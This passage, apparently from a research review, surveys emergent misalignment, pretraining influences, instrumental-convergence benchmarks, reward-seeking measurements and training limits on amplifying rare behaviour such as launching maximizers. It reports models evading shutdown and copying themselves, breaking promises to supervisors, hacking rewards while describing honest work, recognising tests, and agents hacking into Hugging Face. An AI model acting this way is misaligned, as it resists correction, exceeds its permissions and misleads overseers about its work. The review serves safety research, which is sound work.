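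Real training gives this some support. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. On their larger question sets, the biggest such advantage was only two to five points on a 100-point scale. But all these runs may have reached much the same solution, so a different kind of training might still find a narrow one.

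Li and colleagues dispute a related earlier claim by Soligo's team that different harmful datasets move models in nearly the same direction. In the open model Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. Models may learn one of several broad lessons, depending on the data.

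*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* finds that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoids the misalignment. The toy calculation predicts some delay, because medical prompts get both parts of the rise and other prompts get only one. But if the broad lesson were far easier to learn, the delay should be short.

### Did the model lose its safety training?

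Giordani offers a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning on insecure code may just undo the training that made the model a well-behaved assistant, so it behaves like the pretrained model again.

Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the assistant, and the assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. He measured the probability each gave to an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The assistant's probability was much lower than the other two, which were very similar. After the words "I wish I could", the assistant concentrated its probability on continuations such as "help", while the other two spread theirs more widely, over words that included "control" and "erase". Fine-tuning also moved the assistant's later-layer activations on insecure code back towards those of the pretrained model.

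Other research shows that safety training is fragile. Reddy and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples, chosen because their gradients aligned with those of harmful examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists or mathematics questions. The fine-tuning raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from the model to over 70%, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 examples picked at random.

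But the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment, all in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. Fine-tuning might have damaged its other training as an assistant, but Zhang and colleagues note that Betley's team saw signs of emergent misalignment in a pretrained model too.

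If forgetting causes the effect, fine-tuning on harmless data should cause it too. Kaczér and colleagues report that it can, but much more weakly. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted ones caused more. Forgetting therefore probably contributes to the effect, but the content of the data explains most of it.

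The OpenAI team's experiments also suggest that a behaviour's starting rate matters less in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. When they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, a version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. The team found no such gap with supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that reinforcement learning depends more on the initial model because it learns from that model's own outputs. If so, making a behaviour rarer before training protects less against bad demonstrations than against a bad reward.

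### Where did the behaviour come from?

If fine-tuning brings back the pretrained model's behaviour, the two models should give harmful answers to the same questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing fine-tuned Qwen models with their pretrained versions, question by question. They drew 50 or 100 answers to each question, had an AI judge score how harmless each answer was, and correlated both the average scores and how much the scores varied.

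| Question set | Questions | Correlation of average scores | Correlation of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original emergent misalignment questions | 24 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| General user questions | 1,414 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Harmfulness questions | 320 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

These are averages over several fine-tuned models. A correlation of 0.3 means the pretrained model's scores account for about 9% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's. Most of the individual correlations on the two larger sets were statistically significant, but none of the correlations between average scores on the 24 original questions were significant.

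The correlation may not reflect inheritance. Some questions get harmful answers from almost any model, so even two unrelated models would show a positive correlation. Comparing the fine-tuned models with a pretrained model from another family would show how much of the 0.3 this explains, and Zhang and colleagues list that as future work. They measured the correlation only in Qwen models, and pretrained models aren't good at following instructions. On the evidence so far, the fine-tuned models resemble their pretrained versions a little, but they haven't simply gone back to them.

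Pretraining could still contribute to the behaviour that a small fine-tune brings out. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on 500 or 1,000 of these documents, lightly edited, didn't reliably cause misalignment and often made the models incoherent. When an AI model rewrote the same material as questions and answers, fine-tuning on 1,000 pairs raised Gemma 3 27B's misalignment rate to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents at the same learning rate. One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role.

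Fine-tuning can bring out a behaviour even when the data contains no obvious examples of it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then having it write sequences of numbers. Training a model on those numbers could cause misalignment, even after the researchers had removed any with sinister associations, such as 666.

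Tice and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that pretraining matters, because they pretrained models from scratch on different data. With ordinary web text, their model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on one set of questions. This fell to 31% when they filtered out most text about AI, and to 9% when they instead added synthetic stories about well-behaved AI. Each question had two options, so 45% is close to chance and doesn't show a preference for misbehaviour. But the differences show that pretraining text affects how a model predicts an AI will act.

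For these questions, at least, misaligned choices weren't rare in the pretrained model. Assistant training had made much of the behaviour in this section less likely, and fine-tuning made it more likely again. A rise from 0.1% to 24% is still a large amplification over the assistant, and a developer who uses the assistant as the reference policy should worry about it. The rise is weaker evidence about behaviour that was already one in a million before any assistant training. By the gradient argument, rarity alone wouldn't stop fine-tuning from amplifying such behaviour. But if the behaviour hardly occurs in the pretraining text, the model may have no strong feature for fine-tuning to amplify, so the overlap with other behaviour could be tiny.

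A system can also launch a maximizer without being malicious. The system that hands the forty-ward rota to a search program is behaving like a hard-working employee who takes a shortcut. Strengthening a malicious character might make the system want to rule the hospital without making it any more likely to take this shortcut. The data most likely to encourage the shortcut would show competent, well-meaning engineers solving hard problems by launching the strongest optimizer they have, and no filter for harmful content would remove those examples.

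## Does training make models more inclined towards maximizing goals?

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how often a model builds or endorses maximizers before and after training. A direct test would give successive versions of one model the same hard jobs, working tools and a chance to launch an unlimited search, then count the launches. It would also ask each version whether it approved of such a search. Researchers have instead measured related behaviour, and each measure could change without any change in the tail mass:

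| Evidence | What researchers count | Why it may not track maximizers |
|---|---|---|
| Choices about a successor | Whose goals or identity the successor continues | A loyal successor can still be a maximizer |
| Stated desires | Answers about power, resources and shutdown | A model may build things it never says it wants |
| Plans in risky scenarios | Proposals to deceive, self-copy or avoid shutdown | A mild optimizer might propose these too, and a proposal isn't a launch |
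| Siding with the grader | How far beliefs about the grader change behaviour | Pleasing a grader may take very little optimization |

### Choices about a successor

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of building maximizers. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to when a model uses it. One version of each model learned that "I" refers to its weights, and others learned that it refers to their objective, their preferences, their running process or their whole model family. Each version trained on 1,200 dialogues, and a separate AI model checked that none of the dialogues stated or implied a preference, an intention or an action.

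Before this fine-tuning, models with control over a successor handed that control to the operator 96% of the time. Afterwards, the versions whose "I" could exist in several places at once tended to build the successor as a continuation of themselves.

The versions that identified with their weights also became more willing to copy AI systems for no practical benefit. In one scenario, a proposal would copy an unrelated AI system into an environment that already had everything it needed. Approval rose from 0% in the original models to 29% in these versions. Approval for copying the model itself rose from 15% to 53%.

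Here too, fine-tuning made a rare choice common without training examples that showed it, but the result is much weaker evidence about maximizers. The models picked from labelled options after a single message and didn't build anything. The options differed in whose self would continue, not in how hard the successor would optimize. The successor question from Tice and colleagues has the same limitation. At least some of Hao and Ho's starting models were already assistants, so the 96% isn't a rate for pretrained models.

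### Stated desires for power

For *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write large sets of test questions, then put the questions to models of different sizes with different amounts of training on human feedback. Models with more of this training expressed a greater desire to avoid shutdown. Larger models expressed more desire to acquire resources and to preserve their current goals.

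This was early evidence that ordinary training could push models' stated goals in an unwelcome direction. But it covered only what models said, and the models of 2022 could do little to act on those goals.

Later work suggests that the effect depends on the stage of training and on the data. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels followed the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through its training as an assistant. Its safety-related values increased during supervised fine-tuning and decreased during DPO (training on preference pairs). The researchers could predict these changes fairly well from the DPO dataset alone, without training anything (rank correlation 0.741). This suggests that the content of the preference data matters more than preference training itself, and that developers could check for such shifts before training.

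### InstrumentalEval

Almost any goal gives a capable agent some reason to stay running, gather resources and avoid interference, a tendency called *instrumental convergence*. In February 2025, He and colleagues introduced *InstrumentalEval*, a benchmark that tests for it with 76 written scenarios. A second model labels each answer as showing the tendency or not. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), which uses the same scenarios, counts an answer as showing it if the answer proposes or endorses a strategy such as evading monitoring or copying itself. The benchmark therefore doesn't separate endorsing a strategy from planning one, and it gives the model no way to launch anything.

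Two sets of published results for GPT-4o, one from the original code and one from a later implementation, show what the overall rate consists of. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| Task | Scenarios | Hits, original code | Hits, later implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading shutdown | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Running multiple AI copies | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Hiding unwanted behaviour | 11 | 5 | 6 |
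| Strategically appearing aligned | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Deceptive behaviour | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Hacking computer systems | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| All tasks | 76 | 43 (57%) | 41 (54%) |

Nearly half the hits come from shutdown scenarios. If developers trained GPT-4o to accept shutdown every time and changed nothing else, its overall rate in the later implementation would fall from 54% to 29%. Its willingness to run multiple copies, the task most similar to building a successor, would not change.

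He et al. reported higher rates of this behaviour in models trained directly by reinforcement learning than in models trained on human feedback. But they compared different models, so the gap could also come from differences in size, pretraining data, safety training or how long the models reason before answering.

A different choice of models can reverse the result. GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, scored 54% in the later implementation, whereas the open reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 12% at the end of its reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged the answers in both cases, but with different scoring instructions. A comparison like this, in either direction, is poor evidence of whether reinforcement learning makes models safer or more dangerous.

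### One model at sixteen checkpoints

The OLMo figure comes from Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, who avoided the problem by following a single model. They ran the same 76 scenarios on 16 *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved during training. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, grades each answer. The rate rose and then fell:

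| Checkpoint | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| RLVR, final | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning started. The DPO checkpoint had ten more hits than the supervised one, and the checkpoint at step 200 of reinforcement learning had only six more than that. The increase during DPO fits the drop in safety-related values that Sun and colleagues saw at the same stage in a sibling model. The step 200 checkpoint also stands out partly because it was the highest of 13 intermediate ones.

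The evidence for the final fall is stronger. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, 13 scenarios stopped producing a hit and three started. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a preliminary test of the 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5% to 22.4%. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that RLVR may narrow a model's behaviour around the reasoning that its automatic checks reward, without creating an open-ended pressure towards power.

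They also checked whether the wording of the scenarios explained the pattern, since some describe the bad behaviour in openly harmful terms. Wording accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores.

Two measurement problems still cast doubt on whether the final model is less inclined to pursue power. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final checkpoint's answers but on only 55% at step 200. That 55% is little better than chance, so the height of the peak is very uncertain. Answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens, and reasoning models often write more than that before reaching a conclusion. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, the judges may have seen fewer finished plans.

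The model may also have become better at recognizing tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo that differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. The later version said roughly twice as often that it was being evaluated, and earlier research had found that this awareness inflates measured safety. Some of the fall on InstrumentalEval could therefore have come from the model behaving better when it recognized a test. In addition, none of the 16 checkpoints was a base model. According to *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, base models sometimes answer these scenarios with nonsense, which makes that baseline hard to measure.

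### Pleasing the grader

A test that a model recognizes is a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere, and reward-seeking makes this problem worse. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders:

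1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, about a fictional world where OpenAI's grader rewards one harmless coding habit and users prefer the opposite one. For example, the grader might reward single quotation marks while users prefer double ones.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
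3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and counted how often each copy used single quotation marks.
4. They took the difference between the two rates, in log-odds. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, so they give the model no AI behaviour to imitate. The swap matters because a model that learns only the grader's preferences may assume that users share them, as happened in early experiments without an opposing preference.

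The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. How much they favored one of those other authorities over another changed comparatively little. The shift towards the grader was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer agentic coding tasks, which are more like the jobs where a model might launch a maximizer.

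They then tried a conflict with higher stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the late checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise by nearly 70, and the early checkpoint's by about two. When the late checkpoint believed that finishing the task was what counted, it broke its promise 87% of the time, which was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents.

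To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks they could pass by editing the tests. This training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. In another check, a model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four evaluations, so the size of any single gap is hard to interpret. But a bias in the documents can't explain why the gap grew between checkpoints.

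The released version of o3 had safety training after this run, so these rates don't describe the product people used. The researchers also warn that they studied one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks.

### The attempt on Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji reported that the effect didn't appear when they tried the same method on Olmo 3 during a course in AI safety research. Olmo 3 is a good candidate because its developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR.

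Scale is one possible explanation. OpenAI hasn't published o3's size, but o3 was among the strongest models of 2025, while the Olmo 3 reasoning models have 7 and 32 billion parameters. A model can't aim at its grader's approval without some idea that a grader exists and what the grader rewards, and a weaker model may understand this less well.

The training also differed. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO before RLVR, and its reinforcement learning may have been too short or too easy for the model to benefit from guessing what the grader would reward. The mix of environments could also matter if varied training favours general strategies.

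The third possibility is that the method missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they say a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup. They fine-tuned all the weights of the o3 checkpoints, whereas vigji used adapters, small sets of extra weights. Adapters can't be the whole explanation, because the gpt-oss-120b results also came from adapters. A positive control would help settle this. If the same documents produced a large gap in a copy of Olmo 3 trained to please its grader, the original null result would be much more convincing.

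In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), who supervised the o3 study, calls current models "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. That may well be true of the strongest models. But the Olmo 3 result and Kimi K2.5's gap of only 2 points before Redwood's training suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make models reward-seeking.

### Why a reward-seeker may not be a maximizer

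Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, though people often confuse them. As Meinke explains, a simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A model is seeking reward without hacking it if it considers faking its test results but does the work properly because it decides that a grader would notice.

Maximizing also differs from reward-seeking, because it concerns how hard a system searches rather than whose approval it wants. Suppose a reward-seeking model has to plan the forty-ward rota and believes that its grader checks only whether every ward has enough nurses. The model can stop once every ward does. If it launched a search program instead, that program would have no concept of a grader, but it would keep looking for a higher score for as long as it ran.

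A reward-seeker has a reason to launch a successor when doing so raises its reward on the current episode. Suppose it expects to score 0.90 by filling the rota itself.

- A search program that finishes in ten minutes and scores 0.98 is worth launching.
- A new scheduling model that would score 0.99 but takes a week to train is worth nothing, because the grader will have scored the episode by then.
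- If the grader deducts 0.10 for launching an unlimited search, the search program is worth only 0.88, and the model does the job itself.
- If the model thinks the grader will notice only half the time, the expected deduction is 0.05. The search program is then worth 0.93, so the model launches it.

A reward-seeking model therefore has little reason to build a successor for the distant future, but it may delegate quickly and carelessly, as in the rota example. Its behaviour also depends on how much oversight it expects, so closely watched tests could miss this carelessness.

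How far ahead such a model looks depends on what it treats as an episode. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research argues that a model rewarded after building a single training environment is unlikely to have time to disempower anyone before the reward arrives. If it treats its whole deployment as one long episode, taking over becomes a much more plausible way to get a high reward, and building successors could become worthwhile even if it takes a lot of time and resources. Some models might care only about the return on each action, which would make a takeover harder to coordinate. But when the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models, these models behave exactly like ones that care about the whole episode.

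Real models may not pursue reward consistently enough for this to apply fully. One view in the online discussion *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* is that o3's goal of solving the task is limited to certain coding contexts, and that it wouldn't seize control of its reward if it could. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gives some support to the idea that these habits are partly specific to context. In its four test environments, models learned to exploit loopholes such as an exposed score field, but the exploits carried over to other tasks only in limited ways.

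Meinke's counterexample comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that act, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high reward. If so, a model can go to extreme lengths for a score on one evaluation, even if it has no plans beyond that evaluation.

Redwood Research proposes a more direct test of what a model would do with this kind of freedom. Developers would give the model full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should do this if it believes the developers. But Redwood warns that training against this kind of evidence might produce a model that merely distrusts the test, or one that seeks lasting influence over the AI's behaviour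 and will give up reward to keep it. The latter would have a much stronger reason to care about its successors, because they could preserve its influence after the episode ends.

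## Which training regimes keep rare behaviour rare?

A developer who wants a model to stay mild can choose a training regime with a proven limit on how much more frequent any behaviour can become, or one that has kept bad behaviour uncommon in experiments. The proven limit covers behaviour that nobody thought to test, but it restricts good rare behaviour just as strictly. Regimes supported by experiments usually reduce capability less, but the experiments concern behaviour that occurs in a few percent of answers, not in one run in a million.

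### Picking the best of N attempts

*Best-of-N sampling* does not change the model's weights. The model makes N independent attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer uses the highest-scoring one. Suppose each attempt launches a maximizer with probability p.

1. The chosen attempt can contain a launch only if at least one of the N attempts does.
2. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.
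3. This is never more than Np, because the chance that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances.

The same argument works for any single output, so best-of-N can raise its probability by at most a factor of N, whatever the grader rewards. With N = 100, a one-in-a-million behaviour reaches at most one in 10,000, the same limit as with a 0.01-quantilizer. If one plan in 200 launches a maximizer and those plans always score highest, best-of-100 picks one 39% of the time, compared with 50% for the quantilizer.

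When an agent has working tools, all N attempts have real effects, so a discarded attempt may have launched a maximizer before the grader saw it. The bound covers this case because step 2 counts a launch in any attempt. But rejecting every attempt that launches a maximizer does not lower the risk unless the attempts run in a sandbox.

The proof assumes that each attempt is a whole episode, because caps on separate steps would multiply over the episode. The method takes N times the compute and helps little with very hard tasks. If the model solves a task once in a million attempts, a developer needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of a success.

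### Training on the winners

Developers can avoid generating N attempts every time by fine-tuning the model on the winning attempts, so that it produces similar answers on the first try. If the model learned the winners' distribution exactly, the cap of N would still apply. A second round of selection and fine-tuning would raise the cap to N², because the caps multiply.

Real fine-tuning doesn't copy a distribution exactly, and the cap doesn't account for the errors. Suppose one winner in 10,000 contains a maximizer launch, and the winners' KL divergence from the fine-tuned model is only 0.01 nats per episode. Under the budget inequality with the two policies swapped, the model could still launch a maximizer in about 1% of episodes, a hundred times the rate among the winners. Few fine-tuning runs would fit the winners nearly that closely.

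Whether the model uses this freedom depends on what the winners have in common. If the best rotas tend to come from aggressive search code, training on them could make launches more likely through the shared weights, even if the developer has deleted every launch from the data. After this kind of training, the cap is only a prediction that the developer has to test. To keep the guarantee, the developer must go on sampling from the original reference and making the extra attempts.

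### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

A KL penalty charges little for a huge increase in a rare behaviour because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖γ) = average over a drawn from π of π(a)/γ(a), minus 1.

If the chi-squared divergence from the base model is at most X, the fine-tuned model's launch rate is at most p + √(p(1 − p)X), where p is the base model's launch rate. This is equivalent to limiting the order-2 Rényi divergence to log(1 + X). With X = 1, a one-in-a-million behaviour can reach about 0.1%.

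The difference is larger when developers use the divergence as a penalty and maximize the average reward minus λχ². The best policy follows from a short argument:

1. Moving a little probability to output a changes the objective in proportion to r(a) − 2λπ(a)/γ(a).
2. At the optimum, this quantity has the same value, m, for every output the policy still produces. Otherwise it would pay to move probability from one output to another.
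3. So π(a)/γ(a) = (r(a) − m)/(2λ) wherever the reward exceeds m, and zero elsewhere.
4. Averaged over the reference, these ratios must come to 1. This makes m at least r̄ − 2λ, where r̄ is the reference's average reward.
5. The amplification factor is therefore at most 1 + (r(a) − r̄)/(2λ).

Under a KL penalty, amplification grows exponentially with the reward advantage. Here it grows only in a straight line. For rewards between 0 and 1, the caps are:

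| λ | Cap under a KL penalty | Cap under a chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 11 |
| 0.001 | a 435-digit number | 501 |

The same λ isn't equally strict in both columns, because the chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence. A fairer test compares the penalties at settings that permit about the same useful improvement. On a pass/fail task that the reference passes half the time, ideal training can reach a 100% pass rate under a chi-squared penalty with λ = 0.25. Under a KL penalty, reaching even 99% requires a λ of about 0.22. On another task, where only launching a maximizer earns a reward, those settings would let a one-in-a-million launch rate grow to three in a million under chi-squared and to 99 in a million under KL.

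What the penalty compares also matters. In *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of a self-driving car on a road beside a cliff. One sharp turn hardly changes the car's average choice of action but leaves the car at the bottom of the cliff. They prove that in some environments a policy can lose nearly all the achievable reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence per step, while the best policy needs an arbitrarily large one. No penalty on actions works well in these environments, because any penalty strong enough to prevent the disaster also prevents the improvement.

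They propose comparing *occupancy measures*, which record the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each situation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference between two policies' average rewards is at most the total difference between their occupancy measures. This holds for any such reward, including one nobody has managed to write down.

Launching a maximizer is a lot like the sharp turn. Suppose a model launches one at its first step, which the reference would do one time in a million, and then copies the reference for 10,000 steps. Its KL divergence averages only 0.0014 nats per step. But a maximizer is running for almost the whole episode, which almost never happens under the reference, so the two occupancy measures hardly overlap.

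A limit on the plain difference between occupancy measures is a form of total variation limit, so it is still too loose for rare events. Laidlaw's team later switched to a chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures in *Correlated Proxies*, and Huang and colleagues proposed chi-squared regularization for language models. With a chi-squared limit of 1, if the reference policy spends a millionth of its time alongside a maximizer, the trained policy can spend at most about 0.1% of its time that way.

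Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second network to tell the two policies' situations apart. If that network was trained on few or no launches, its estimate is likely to be least accurate for the situations that matter most here.

### Agreement between models

Consensus sampling accepts an output to the extent that several models agree on its probability. The chance that it produces a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, where R is the number of tries.

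Kalai and colleagues prove that consensus sampling's outputs have exactly the same distribution as those of a procedure in which the safe models write R candidates and the unsafe models can then pick one or reject them all. This equivalence helps explain the bound, because it means consensus sampling is no worse than best-of-R with an adversarial grader.

A developer could use the algorithm to restore a cap that training has removed, by running it with s = 1 on only the fine-tuned model and its reference. The pair can launch a maximizer at most R times as often as the reference, however training changed the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model has become an exact 0.01-quantilizer, the two distributions overlap by 1%, and with R = 100 the pair returns an answer 63% of the time. If the fine-tuned model instead launches a maximizer in every episode, the pair almost always returns nothing.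 Kalai and colleagues point out that with s = 1 a single hostile model can cause this outcome.

The main drawback is that the method may return no answer. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of getting no answer after ten tries is at most 35%. But the overlap between two language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the text. Overlap is much easier to achieve on short, constrained outputs such as a yes-or-no decision. It might therefore make more sense to require agreement among several models on whether a process may start than on a 2,000-token transcript.

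In a small test with an image generator, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such pictures in 30 prompts at any setting from one to four tries. As the number of tries rose, the share of prompts that got no picture at all fell from 37% to zero. Thirty prompts can't rule out a failure rate of 10%, so the theorem is much better evidence than the test.

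*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by tracking acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and excluding models that appear unsafe for the task, which could reduce the number of empty replies. The original guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so an agent that samples this way at every step can accumulate risk over a long job.

### Five defences in one experiment

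A company that lets customers fine-tune its models may want a defence that works during training, so that it doesn't have to run several models for every answer. Kaczér and colleagues compared five such defences on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, all of which can cause emergent misalignment. Then they asked it 24 general questions, many times each.

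- The *KL term* adds 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model to the training loss.
- The *feature-distance penalty* discourages changes in the model's internal activations.
- *Preventive steering* adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have no need to move that way themselves. The developer removes it afterwards.
- *Inoculation prompting* tells the model during training that it is evil and malicious. Bad answers then follow from the instruction, which leaves less reason for the model's normal character to change.
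- *Interleaving* mixes in ordinary, helpful answers, equal to 5% of the training data. The best version selects answers that deliberately misaligned models find much less likely than the original model does, and leaves out refusals.

The 7-billion-parameter model gave these results with the legal data:

| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to legal questions | Incoherent answers to general questions |
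|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 0% | 1.1% |
| No defence | 25.29% | 22.73% | 22.7% |
| KL term | 2.21% | 8.73% | 2.3% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 26.75% | 22.03% | 19.9% |
| Preventive steering | 1.00% | 3.93% | 5.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.46% | 18.07% | 13.6% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.33% | 21.20% | 20.0% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 0.79% | 21.73% | 15.0% |

The researchers counted a high figure in the third column as a success, because it means the defence doesn't stop customers from teaching the model something unusual.

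The KL term cut general misalignment by 91%, to 2.21%, but that is still about 28 times the model's rate before fine-tuning. Even the best result in the table is ten times the rate before fine-tuning. A large improvement over an undefended run therefore doesn't show that a defence keeps rare behaviour rare.

The factor of 28 is very uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 2,400 answers, in which 0.08% would be two answers and 2.21% about 53. With those counts, sampling error alone would allow a factor anywhere from seven to more than 200. Each percentage also comes from a single training run, so another run with the same settings might give a noticeably different one.

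The ranking of the defences also changes with model size. On the legal data, the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40.8% of the time without a defence, 5.8% with the KL term, 4.5% with inoculation prompting, 4.0% with selected interleaving and 0.6% with preventive steering. Selected interleaving had ranked first on the smaller model, but here preventive steering did better.

To test whether the defences interfere with learning, Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task where the symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 30–38% on the three harder levels. With the KL term it scored 0–1%, no better than before training, while interleaving had almost no effect on learning. The KL term did not lower the score on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the model scored 45% with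 it and 42% without.

The defences were also tested in reinforcement learning on school mathematics, using a 3-billion-parameter model and averaging over three runs. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a defence and to 88% with a KL coefficient of 0.1, but fell to 61% with a coefficient of 1. Interleaving at 5% again caused no loss of performance. Preventive steering at the strength used in the table reduced accuracy to 38%. Interleaving seems the best default of the five defences, although it was not always the safest.

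### Prompts the KL term never sees

Kaczér and colleagues calculated the KL term only on the training data. In the legal run, the loss did not measure how the model would answer a question about making money quickly, let alone how it would handle a forty-ward rota. The KL term could affect the model's answers to those prompts only through weights that it also uses to answer legal questions.

On the medical data, the KL term substantially reduced the spillover to general questions, even though it did not measure that spillover. Misaligned answers to general questions rose from 0.08% to 19.8% without the term and to 1.6% with it. Misaligned answers to medical questions rose from 0.23% to 51.7% without the term and to 35.8% with it. In log-odds, the term cut the rise by about 48% on general questions but only about 11% on medical ones.

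Soligo's team found that a little further training without the KL penalty removes this protection. A company that releases a model's weights, or lets another customer fine-tune the model later, can't assume that the next training run will include the penalty.

One alternative is to apply the limit to other prompts as well. Kaczér and colleagues tried a version of interleaving in which the original model wrote the added answers, which left 1.33% misalignment on the legal data. Training on those answers minimizes, up to a constant, the KL divergence of the original model from the fine-tuned one. This form of interleaving therefore works like a KL term on general prompts, but with the two models in the opposite order.

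The order of the two models in the divergence matters for rare behaviour. A divergence averaged over the original model's behaviour barely rises when only the new model makes launches. The defence also covers only the kinds of prompt that developers included. To protect against launches, they would probably need examples of long jobs with working tools, which are far more expensive to produce than chat answers.

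*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports consistent reward hacking in open models trained with reinforcement learning in environments they could cheat. Emergent misalignment was less common with a KL penalty, but the models still learned to hack, and their written reasoning described solving the problem properly. On this evidence, a KL penalty can reduce the spread of bad behaviour while making the original cheating harder to notice.

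### Rewarding good behaviour directly

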